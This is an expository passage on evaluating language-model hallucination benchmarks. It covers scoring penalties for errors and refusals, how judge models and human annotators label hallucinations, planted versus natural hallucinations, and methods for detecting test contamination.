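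AA-Omniscience's rate can also make a model with few errors look bad. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 80%. Another that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 50%, despite making five times as many errors. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### How much should an error cost?

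GPT-4o answered more of the PreciseWikiQA questions correctly, but Llama-3.1-405B made far fewer errors. Which one comes out ahead depends on the penalty. The table gives points per 100 questions:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.2 | −77.3 | 0 |

Llama scores higher than GPT-4o once the penalty for an error exceeds about two thirds of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%. Someone who wants help with a pub quiz may prefer GPT-4o, while someone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Llama. Bang and colleagues didn't tell the models about any penalty, and GPT-4o might have declined to answer more often if they had.

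AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues count an answer that is nearly right but not precise enough as neither right nor wrong. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, an answer of 25 scores zero. The prompt says that declining is better than being wrong, but doesn't state a threshold.

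GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at launch (39%) and had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 so answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Grok 4 about 39%, which gives indices of roughly −10 and 0. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate (36%) but had the highest index, 4.8.

A model that declined every question would also have an index of 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it matters little in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The ranking also follows from the penalty they chose, because if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is usually wrong is worse than no model. But a model that never answers and one that gets half its answers right would both have an index of 0, so readers need to see accuracy as well.

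### When is a refusal correct?

So far, declining has always earned 0, which makes sense when a question has an answer that the model may not know. For other tasks, it can be an error or the only correct response:

| Task | How to score a refusal |
|---|---|
| Closed-book question about a real fact | No points, but not a hallucination |
| Request to describe an invented species or shop | Correct |
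| Question whose answer is in the supplied source | Error |
| Question whose answer is missing from the source | Correct |
| Question on which the source contradicts itself | Incomplete unless the model reports the conflict |

Bang and colleagues, by contrast, call every refusal in the closed-book test PreciseWikiQA a "false refusal" because they assume that the answer was in the training data. But a model may have trained on a page without retaining every detail. If Llama-3.1-405B can't recall who played flute on "Living in the Material World", declining is the honest response. This justification doesn't apply when the model is given a passage that contains the answer.

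One way to check whether a model was right to decline is to ask again and require an answer. Moon did this with OLMo 3, one of the small open models. With the extra line in the prompt, it declined 483 of 500 questions, but when required to answer those, it got 32% right. If an error loses one point, declining all 483 was better than answering them all. But declining also gave up about 155 right answers, so a model that answered only those questions would have scored much higher.

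Labelling every question as one to decline leads to odd results. In one test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplied no evidence with them and counted any answer as a hallucination. The baseline had a hallucination rate of 100%. Under this rule, a model would be hallucinating if it correctly said that nothing in particular happens when you smash a mirror. The paper states that its results measure whether models abstain, not how well they do on TruthfulQA, but the label "hallucination" could easily mislead someone who saw only the 100% figure.

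Testers also need a rule for what counts as a refusal, because many replies don't say "I don't know". Moon compared a judge model, which classified replies by their meaning, with software that searched the first sentence for a refusal phrase. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as refusals and the software counted 1%.

### "I don't know" as a listed option

Adding an "I don't know" option to a multiple-choice question lets a model decline instead of guessing, but if the test counts only correct answers, guessing still scores better on average.

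Under the threshold rule, a random guess among *n* answers scores zero on average if the test deducts 1/(*n* − 1) points for each wrong answer, or a third of a point with four answers. If a model never declines, this penalty gives the same score as the usual correction for chance. But it doesn't discourage educated guesses. A model that can rule out two of the four answers has a 50% chance of being right, so declining is the better choice only if the deduction for an error is more than one point.

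The option can also change how often models decline for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Moon, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated the refusal rate. Naming "I abstain" in the prompt has a similar effect. A model may pick the option because it is offered rather than because its confidence is low. Asking the same questions with and without the option, and varying the stated penalty, would help separate these two explanations.

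A test should score "I don't know" and "The passage doesn't say" differently, although both can look like refusals. "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge, so it should earn 0 in a closed-book test. "The passage doesn't say" is a claim about the source, so it should earn full marks when the answer is missing from the passage and count as an error when the answer is there. A grounded test that offers only "I don't know" can't distinguish a model that noticed the missing evidence from one that failed to understand the passage.

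## Who decides that an answer is a hallucination?

All the scores so far assume someone has marked each answer as right, wrong or hallucinated. A test can produce thousands of answers, so test-makers usually leave the marking to software or a judge model, which compares each answer with a short reference answer. This works when the answer is as short as the reference. But models often add details, and the labelling rule determines whether those details count against the answer.

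Suppose a closed-book test asks where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place, and the reference answer is "Paris". One rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains anything the reference doesn't support, while another does so only if it contains something false.

| Answer | "Unsupported" rule | "False" rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Passes | Passes |
| "Paris, which also hosted the 1924 Games." | Hallucinated | Passes |
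| "Paris, which also hosted the 1936 Games." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Cape Town." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "I'm not sure." | Passes | Passes |

The rules disagree only about the second answer, which is entirely true. The "unsupported" rule treats the word "Paris" as a source that the model should have kept to, although the model never saw it. A factuality test that uses this rule actually measures faithfulness to a one-word source. Its questions and prompts stay the same, so a reader who sees only the hallucination rate can't notice the change.

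### The two criteria

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Jorma Valjakka and three colleagues at the University of Helsinki define both rules formally. For an answer *a* and a set of reference answers R, a value of 1 means hallucinated:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* such that R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* such that R ⊨ ¬c, or *c* is verifiable and false

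Here R ⊭ c means that the reference doesn't give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. A verifiable claim states something specific, such as a name, date or number. "Paris" neither supports nor contradicts the claim about 1924, and the claim is true, so y_faith is 1 and y_fact is 0.

The answer that mentions 1936 fails both criteria, even though it names the right city. It might pass answer matching, because the grader checks only whether the response means the same as the reference. Test-makers therefore also have to decide whether a false detail makes an otherwise correct answer wrong.

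Many studies of hallucination detectors have used cruder rules. Valjakka and colleagues list several that counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3 or 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its score is usually the harmonic mean of the fractions of each text that this sequence covers. If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model answers "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris", the one shared word is one eighth of the model's answer and all of the reference, so the score is 2 × (1/8) × 1 / (1/8 + 1) = 0.22. The answer is correct but falls below both thresholds, so it would be labeled a hallucination just because it's a full sentence.

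### How much does the criterion matter?

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, which gave 900 answers. A human annotator labelled all 900 by the factual criterion and could look up details that the reference didn't settle.

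Seven judge models then labelled the same answers using different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and the judge was not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, a claim didn't count as contradicted just because it was absent from the reference, and true additions were acceptable.

To compare the judges with the annotator, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which, like Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

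κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, while the annotator flagged 153. They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. But a judge that flagged a random 99% of the answers would agree with this annotator about 51% of the time, so κ is only 0.021.

The table shows the share of answers each labeller flagged, calculated from the published error counts, and agreement with the annotator on Mistral's answers.

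| Labeller | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | κ on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% | |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% | 0.706 |
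| Strict entailment | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 0.049 |

Changing GPT-5.4's prompt roughly halved Gemma's apparent hallucination rate without changing a word of its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 barely responded to the change.

This doesn't make Claude the better judge. GPT-5.4's instructions were to flag anything the reference didn't support, and a one-word reference supports very little. Claude had the same instructions but apparently passed many true additions, so it agreed more with the annotator while following its instructions less closely. As Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge, they had no human labels based on the faithfulness criterion, so their results can't show which judge applied it more accurately.

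The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each prompt. Over all 900 answers, κ was 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness versions and 0.71 and 0.74 for the two factual ones, so the criterion clearly made most of the difference.

Another experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. The faithfulness prompt flagged 52.9% of factually correct answers before the additional material was removed and 23.2% afterward, so additions explain a little over half of the false alarms. These rates and the number of labels that changed imply a sample of about 138 correct answers.

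The last row of the table comes from a model that judges whether one text follows logically from another. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had passed, and false alarms made up at least 98% of its errors for each answering model. A reference of just "Paris" doesn't imply that any Olympics took place there, so this method can reject even a simple correct sentence. ROUGE-L had the opposite problem, missing nearly half of the hallucinations once the researchers had tuned its threshold to the human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 that other studies had used.

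The factual prompt also has a weakness. The judge can't look anything up, so its ability to spot a false detail depends on its training in the subject. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B passed 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated.

The human labels aren't perfect either. The results use one annotator's labels, though a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90% of them (κ = 0.81). The judges agreed less with the first annotator on the 258 answers that were cut off at the model's length limit. On the complete answers, the best judges with the factual prompt reached a κ of about 0.8, close to the second annotator's 0.83.

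All the questions were in English, the references were short, and the answers came from small models. Longer answers may well be harder to judge. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers but 18–19% of the longest complete ones.

### What counts as being in the document?

Even in a grounded test, where the model sees the source and the intended criterion is faithfulness, people can disagree about what the source supports. One news article mentions the six green jackets that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected between 1963 and 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find this faithful, while others may find no mention of the Masters in the article and mark the claim as invented.

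Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give such sentences their own label, *Out-Dependent*. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge and *s* is the sentence, then

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

The document alone doesn't imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Their benchmark, VeriGray, applies this and other labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries:

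| Label | Example from a summary | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or implicitly | A jet's "black box" was opened in Moscow on Friday | 76% |
| Out-Dependent | Nicklaus won the Masters six times | 8% |
| Ambiguous | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" | Under 1% |
| Fabricated | Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one | 11% |
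| Contradicting | This is McGregor's eighth title defence (it was his opponent's) | About 3% |

The factory sentence is ambiguous because 2007 could be the year of the protests, which the article supports, or the year of the move, which it doesn't.

Borderline sentences are common enough to change a model's score. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, and another 15% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 6% under a lenient rule that counts only the first group, and about 21% under a strict rule that counts both. If a benchmark doesn't state its rule, each annotator has to decide which borderline sentences count as hallucinations.

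The Out-Dependent label covers both outside knowledge that explains the article and outside facts unrelated to it, which readers may want to separate. Interpreting a green jacket as a Masters win explains what the article says, while adding that Paris hosted the 1924 Olympics would introduce an unrelated fact. Both are Out-Dependent because outside knowledge supports them. A summary could therefore fill up with irrelevant true facts without Ding and colleagues counting any of them as unfaithful.

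### When annotators disagree

FaithBench, a 2025 summarisation benchmark by Bao and colleagues, instead classifies borderline cases by how readers would react. Its annotators could label a passage in a summary *Unwanted*, *Benign* if the source didn't support it but a reader would accept or welcome it, or *Questionable* if people might judge it differently.

Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench and found some of its labels inconsistent. One article describes an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and a summary calls this the plant's "last" explosion. Two of three annotators marked the sentence as Questionable. Another article says the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a summary gives the year as 2014. All the annotators accepted the sentence, although the article doesn't give the date. Both sentences need outside knowledge, so under VeriGray's rule both are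 Out-Dependent.

The sentence about Villegas shows a different problem. Two of four FaithBench annotators called it Questionable and one called it Benign. The article says that the record was for five holes-in-one by all players on the same day, so Villegas didn't tie it with his two. A careful reader could tell this from the article, so a rule about outside knowledge wouldn't have helped. Annotators can therefore disagree because the text is unclear, the rule is unclear or somebody misread the article. Ding and colleagues picked these examples to show errors, so the examples don't indicate how common such errors are in FaithBench.

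VeriGray's labels also depended on people's judgement. Two graduate students made them and had to cite a web page for every Out-Dependent label. Five judge models then looked for possible mistakes, and the students reviewed any label that at least one judge disputed. This check skipped sentences already labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so it could add sentences to the grey area but not remove them. The researchers later tested GPT-5, one of the five judges, as a detector on the finished labels, and its earlier role may have helped its score.

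Even so, GPT-5 missed about 30% of the unfaithful sentences when the researchers left out the grey area. When they included it, detectors mostly misclassified Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. A detector may connect the jacket with the tournament using golf facts from its training data, then label the sentence faithful even though the source text doesn't supply that connection.

Annotators also disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov studied this with Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked the hallucinated words in the same 154 English outputs. They scored each person's marks against the majority of the others, as if that person were a detector. The average F1 score was 0.65 when they counted matching characters but only 0.29 when they required exactly the same boundaries. A detector that scored 0.29 on the exact measure would therefore be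 doing about as well as a person.

Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving metric, Span Coverage F1, which gives credit for any prediction that lies entirely inside a region labeled as hallucinated. On its own, this metric is easy to exploit. Predicting a single character in every labeled region gives a perfect score, although it covers only 3.1% of the hallucinated text on average. They therefore recommend reporting the metric with a measure of how much text the prediction covers.

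### Planted and natural hallucinations

Test-makers can avoid some of these disputes by creating the hallucinations themselves. HaluEval used GPT-3.5 to write deliberately wrong answers, so each one was labeled before anyone read it. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a model can write a correct answer when asked for a wrong one. The bigger problem is that planted errors can look different from the ones models make on their own.

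In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested the same detectors on planted and natural hallucinations. The detectors included a small Mistral model, which they trained separately on each benchmark's labelled examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only a prompt. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The last row, calculated from the published results, shows the score a detector would get by flagging every answer.

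| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The trained detector is nearly perfect on HaluEval and well ahead of Claude, but slightly behind Claude on TRIVIA+. It missed 30% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth, although someone who chose it based on the HaluEval results would expect almost no mistakes.

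Part of the drop comes from the benchmarks' different shares of hallucinated answers. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test and 35% of those in TRIVIA+, and F1 tends to fall as hallucinations become rarer. If the other two benchmarks also had an even mix and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would score about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, still far below 0.996. The trained detector may also have relied on the difference in length between HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers.

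Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ because existing benchmarks had few natural hallucinations about long documents. It has 3,224 samples, and the text supplied with each question averages 9,300 characters, about seven times the average in RAGTruth's question-answering part. Long documents make detection harder. On those over 5,000 characters, the trained detector's F1 score fell to 0.50 and Claude's to 0.62.

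Natural hallucinations are rare enough that annotators spend much of their time reading good answers. To find more of them for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues first gave the questions to a large commercial model and kept only those where its answer overlapped with the reference by less than 0.1 on a ROUGE-L-style measure. They call the resulting hallucinations "organic" because nobody asked the models to make mistakes. Belikova and Rykov use the term *semi-natural* for benchmarks whose makers select or change the conditions to make errors more likely, and TRIVIA+ arguably fits that description. Its 35% hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence of how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

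FaithEval plants false passages as evidence. This differs from planting answers because the tested models still write their own answers, so any mistakes come from the models.

### Checking the judge

People have to label natural answers, and they find long documents difficult too. The 18 annotators who worked on TRIVIA+ were individually right about 77% of the time, even after two rounds of training. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence and removed the least reliable annotators partway through.

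Using a judge model instead is cheaper, but it can make the results circular. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a language model's, only 74.9% of the new labels were correct. They then scored their detectors against both sets:

| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
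| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four detectors score almost the same against human labels, but the two judges appear far better than the others against model labels. The plain version of the same judge apparently supplied those labels, since it also has an accuracy of 74.9% and is missing from this comparison. If so, the two judges were mostly reproducing the labels of a closely related model, including its mistakes.

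Agreement between judge models is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Passing a few simple test cases isn't enough either. Valjakka and colleagues gave their seven judges six easy examples, including a correct answer with a true addition, and every judge labelled all six correctly. One of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed three quarters of the hallucinations in Mistral's answers.

A better check is to have people label a random sample of the actual answers by the criterion that the test is supposed to use, then count the judge's false alarms and misses separately. If the judge flags a share *h* of the hallucinated answers and a share *f* of the good ones, testers can correct the measured hallucination rate with a standard formula:

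true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the answers that people didn't check. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 90% of Llama's hallucinated answers and 12% of its good ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 58.7% of Mistral's answers, and applying Llama's rates gives a corrected hallucination rate of 59.6%. The annotator's figure was 51.0%, so the correction made the estimate slightly worse. GPT-5.4 had wrongly flagged 27% of Mistral's good answers, more than twice the share for Llama.

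Testers therefore need a human-labelled sample from every model they compare, or at least from models that write in a similar way. The samples also can't be very small. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good answers, testers can estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points using 100 good answers, and to within about 3 points using 300.

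## How can one tell whether a test was in the training data?

A test is contaminated if the model's training data or search results contain its items or material that gives away their answers. The material that gives away an answer differs between factuality and faithfulness tests.

For closed-book questions about real things, such as "Where did the 2024 Summer Olympics take place?", Bang and colleagues want the training data to contain the facts but not the questions. This question is contaminated if the model has trained on a published copy of the benchmark that pairs it with "Paris". A model that memorised this pair has, in a sense, learned the fact. But a thousand questions represent millions of facts, and if a model has learned those thousand specially, its score will overstate how many of the millions it has learned.

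A grounded test can be compromised if the model trained on its source, even if the model has never seen the questions. For example, a model that trained on the article about the fictional Greenfield University can answer questions about it from memory, without reading the article during the test.

| Test | Can safely be in the training data | Spoils the item |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question about a real fact | Articles that state the fact | The question with its answer |
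| Question about an invented species or shop | Nothing about it | Any page with the name, including a published list of the test's inventions |
| Question on an invented document | Nothing about it | The document, or the question with its answer |
| Question on an altered document | The original document and the true fact | The altered document, or the question with its altered answer |

Whether training on a web page spoils a test therefore depends on the test. Training on Wikipedia's article about Einstein is fair preparation for a closed-book question about his birthplace, but it spoils a grounded test that supplies the same article.

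Testers have several ways to look for contamination, and most of them don't require the training data:

| Check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | The training data, or a substitute for it |
| Ask the model to fill in a hidden part of an item | The model's answers |
| Compare the published order of the items with shuffled orders | The probability that the model assigns to a given text |
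| Score each item by its least likely tokens | The probability of each token in a given text |
| Compare scores on old items with scores on fresh or reworded ones | The model's answers, and the new items |
| Ask grounded questions without the source | The model's answers |

### Shared word sequences

Developers can search their own training data for a test. They cut each item into overlapping sequences of *n* words, called n-grams, and look for each sequence in the data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of GPT-3 counted an item as contaminated if it shared a single 13-word sequence with the training data. The developers of PaLM, a Google model, required 70% of an item's 8-word sequences to appear there.

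This search can flag a sound factuality item. One PreciseWikiQA question is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" If an encyclopedia article in the training data contains the words "relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951", it shares seven of the question's eight words in the same order, so a search for shared five-word sequences would flag the question. But the match only shows that the model had a chance to learn the fact, which the test requires. Removing every flagged question would leave the ones whose facts the training data barely cover.

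Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give SQuAD as an example of a false alarm. SQuAD is a set of questions on Wikipedia passages, so a search finds its passages in any training data that include Wikipedia. But the paper later lists training on the Wikipedia text behind SQuAD as a form of contamination. Both descriptions can be right, because the overlap is harmless if SQuAD is used to test closed-book knowledge but matters if it is used to test whether a model reads the passage.

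A search for word sequences also misses real leaks. "Where did the 2024 Summer Olympics take place?" has only eight words, so a strict 13-word rule could never flag the question by itself. The search can also miss reworded questions. "Which city hosted the Summer Games of 2024?" has the same answer as "In which city were the 2024 Summer Olympics held?", but the two questions share no more than two words in a row.

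Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, found contaminated items that a search for shared sequences had missed. They built a search engine for the Pile and C4, two large public collections of training text. For each benchmark item, they retrieved up to ten similar documents and compared them with the item. Seventeen volunteers judged 100 items from seven benchmarks and found 23 whose meaning matched a retrieved document. ChatGPT's similarity ratings agreed with the volunteers' judgements better than measures of shared wording did.

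TruthfulQA overlapped substantially with both collections. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because much of its material came from websites, particularly Wikipedia. Such overlap is harmless in a factuality test unless the pages also contain the benchmark's questions.

Researchers without access to a model's training data have to search a substitute. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used Bing and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to look for items from six multiple-choice benchmarks online. Between 1% and 47% of the items were contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Search engines limit the length of a query, so the method couldn't handle long reading passages, which matter most in a grounded test. The method also can't find copies in private training data.

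Finding test items in the training data doesn't show that they raised the score. In the same report, models generally did significantly better on the contaminated items of the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

### Filling in a hidden part

Deng and colleagues also had models fill in missing parts of test questions. In one version, the tester hides an important word, as in "Where did ___ cookies originate?", and asks the model to supply it. Many words would fit, including "sweet" and "chocolate chip", so answering "fortune" suggests that the model has seen the question. In the other version, the tester shows a multiple-choice question with its right answer and asks the model to supply a hidden *wrong* option. Knowing the subject helps less here, because a question has countless possible wrong answers.

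The table shows how often models supplied the exact missing text. For the second column, the prompt also included the web link that TruthfulQA lists as the question's source.

| Model | TruthfulQA, hidden word | The same, with link | TruthfulQA, hidden option | MMLU, hidden option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16% | 25% | 12% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 29% | 10% | 57% |
| Claude 2 | 23% | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
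| Mistral 7B | 9% | 11% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The MMLU results are hard to explain without contamination. GPT-4 was right more than half the time, even though Deng and colleagues had removed questions with similar options. When they trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its success rate rose to nearly 100%, so the check responds to leaked items.

The TruthfulQA results are weaker evidence. The link may reveal the missing word, since the address of an article about fortune cookies probably contains "fortune". Deng and colleagues also didn't apply their filter for similar options to TruthfulQA, although its lists often include several wordings of the same myth. Given "smoking weed" as a wrong answer, a model could predict "smoking marijuana" without having been trained on the question.

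The threshold for a match also matters a lot. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a study of ways to reduce contamination, treats an average ROUGE-L score above 0.4 between the guesses and the hidden options as a sign of contamination, and so flags gemma-7b, a small Google model, on TruthfulQA. In Deng and colleagues' results, ChatGPT scored 0.46 on TruthfulQA, GPT-4 0.43 and Mistral 7B 0.61, so the same rule would flag all three, though none of them gave the exact option more than 15% of the time. TruthfulQA's options often repeat the wording of the question, which raises the ROUGE-L score of any sensible guess.

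A low success rate doesn't prove that the test was absent from a model's training data either. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried kept giving the right answer to the question instead of filling in the missing wrong one. A model that misunderstands the task in this way fails the check even if it has memorised the test.

Later work shows that this check can flag far more questions than a text search. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a search for copied wording flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, while having models guess hidden parts flagged 72.5% on average across six models. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the items but never reproduced one exactly. The paper interprets this as a sign of memorisation spread thinly through the model, but a strong model could also produce partial matches by reasoning about which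 words fit. The paper argues that its methods support one another because they rank the categories of questions in the same order, but their estimates of how much of the test leaked differ about fivefold.

### The order of the questions

A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of its questions, which it couldn't work out from knowledge of the subject. Oren and colleagues test for this by joining the questions into one long text, getting the probability that the model assigns to it, and repeating this with the questions in shuffled orders. If the published order was random, only a model that has seen the file should tend to assign that order a higher probability than the shuffled ones.

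Suppose the tester tries *m* shuffled orders, and *b* of them are more probable than the published one. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the set, is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If only one of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p = 2/100 = 0.02. An unfamiliar order would rank in the top two of 100 only 2% of the time. If no shuffle is more probable, p = 0.01, and the tester needs more shuffles to get a lower value.

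Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a faster version. They divide the set into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks differs from zero. If 50 blocks have an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, then t = 2/(5/√50) = 2.83, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

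To see how well this works, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets. TruthfulQA, which appeared ten times, gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹³. The statistical test missed three other sets that each appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further runs with one to seven copies, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

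They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks, which didn't include TruthfulQA. Most results showed no sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on an easy set of science questions, but with about 30 tests, the chance of getting a value that low by luck is roughly 3%.

Unlike a search for shared sequences, this test won't flag a factuality benchmark just because the training data contain the facts. A Wikipedia article about Einstein can teach a model where he was born, but not which question comes before the one about his birthplace in the benchmark. The test is therefore unsuitable for finding grounded items whose sources have leaked, because the model could have learned every document without seeing the benchmark file. It will also miss a leak if the developers trained on the questions in random order.

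False alarms occur when the published order wasn't random. If a file numbers its questions or groups them by topic, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and Oren and colleagues left out 14 because the test flagged them even for models that couldn't have trained on them. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before publication and say that they did, which takes little effort and makes the test valid later.

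### The least likely tokens

The order test applies to a whole set, whereas a *membership test* is meant to show whether a particular text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues' membership test, Min-K% Prob, is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability. If the model trained on the text, even the unusual words should be fairly predictable.

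The tester gets the probability of each token given the tokens before it, keeps the *k*% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only these *E* least likely tokens. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20, so the score for a ten-token question uses only two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is −3.5. If they are 0.001 and 0.01, it is −5.8. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data.

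To test this, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. Half were old enough for the models to have trained on them, and the rest described events from 2023 onwards. The average AUROC was 0.72, meaning an old article scored higher than a new one 72% of the time. But a model may assign lower probability to recent names and events whether or not it was trained on the particular article, so some of that success may come from detecting the article's date.

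They also put 200 TruthfulQA questions in a small training set and held back another 200 for comparison. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74. When they lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, by a factor of ten, the AUROC fell to 0.56. Film reviews, which are much longer than TruthfulQA's questions, were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.98 at the higher learning rate. Longer texts were also easier to detect on WikiMIA, which suggests that short factual questions are harder to detect.

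*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training text. Many TruthfulQA questions use common words, such as the one about smashing a mirror. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tests TruthfulQA for contamination using a threshold taken from the Wikipedia articles in WikiMIA, so a difference in vocabulary between the questions and the articles could easily look like contamination.

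Other researchers have had worse results. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested five membership tests on models trained on the Pile, so the researchers knew exactly which texts the models had seen. Most of the tests performed close to chance on models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this partly to the models being trained on a huge collection and seeing each text only a few times.

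More recent evaluations largely agree with earlier ones. Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, note that results vary greatly between experimental settings. The comparison in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives Min-K% average scores of 56 to 62 on original texts and 53 to 58 on reworded ones. These appear to be AUROC values in percent, which would make detection on reworded texts only slightly better than chance.

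Stronger membership inference tests train many extra models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text makes. Hayes et al. (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that these tests work to some extent, but with an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings. Randomness in training also made many of the tests' decisions about individual texts no more stable than a coin flip.

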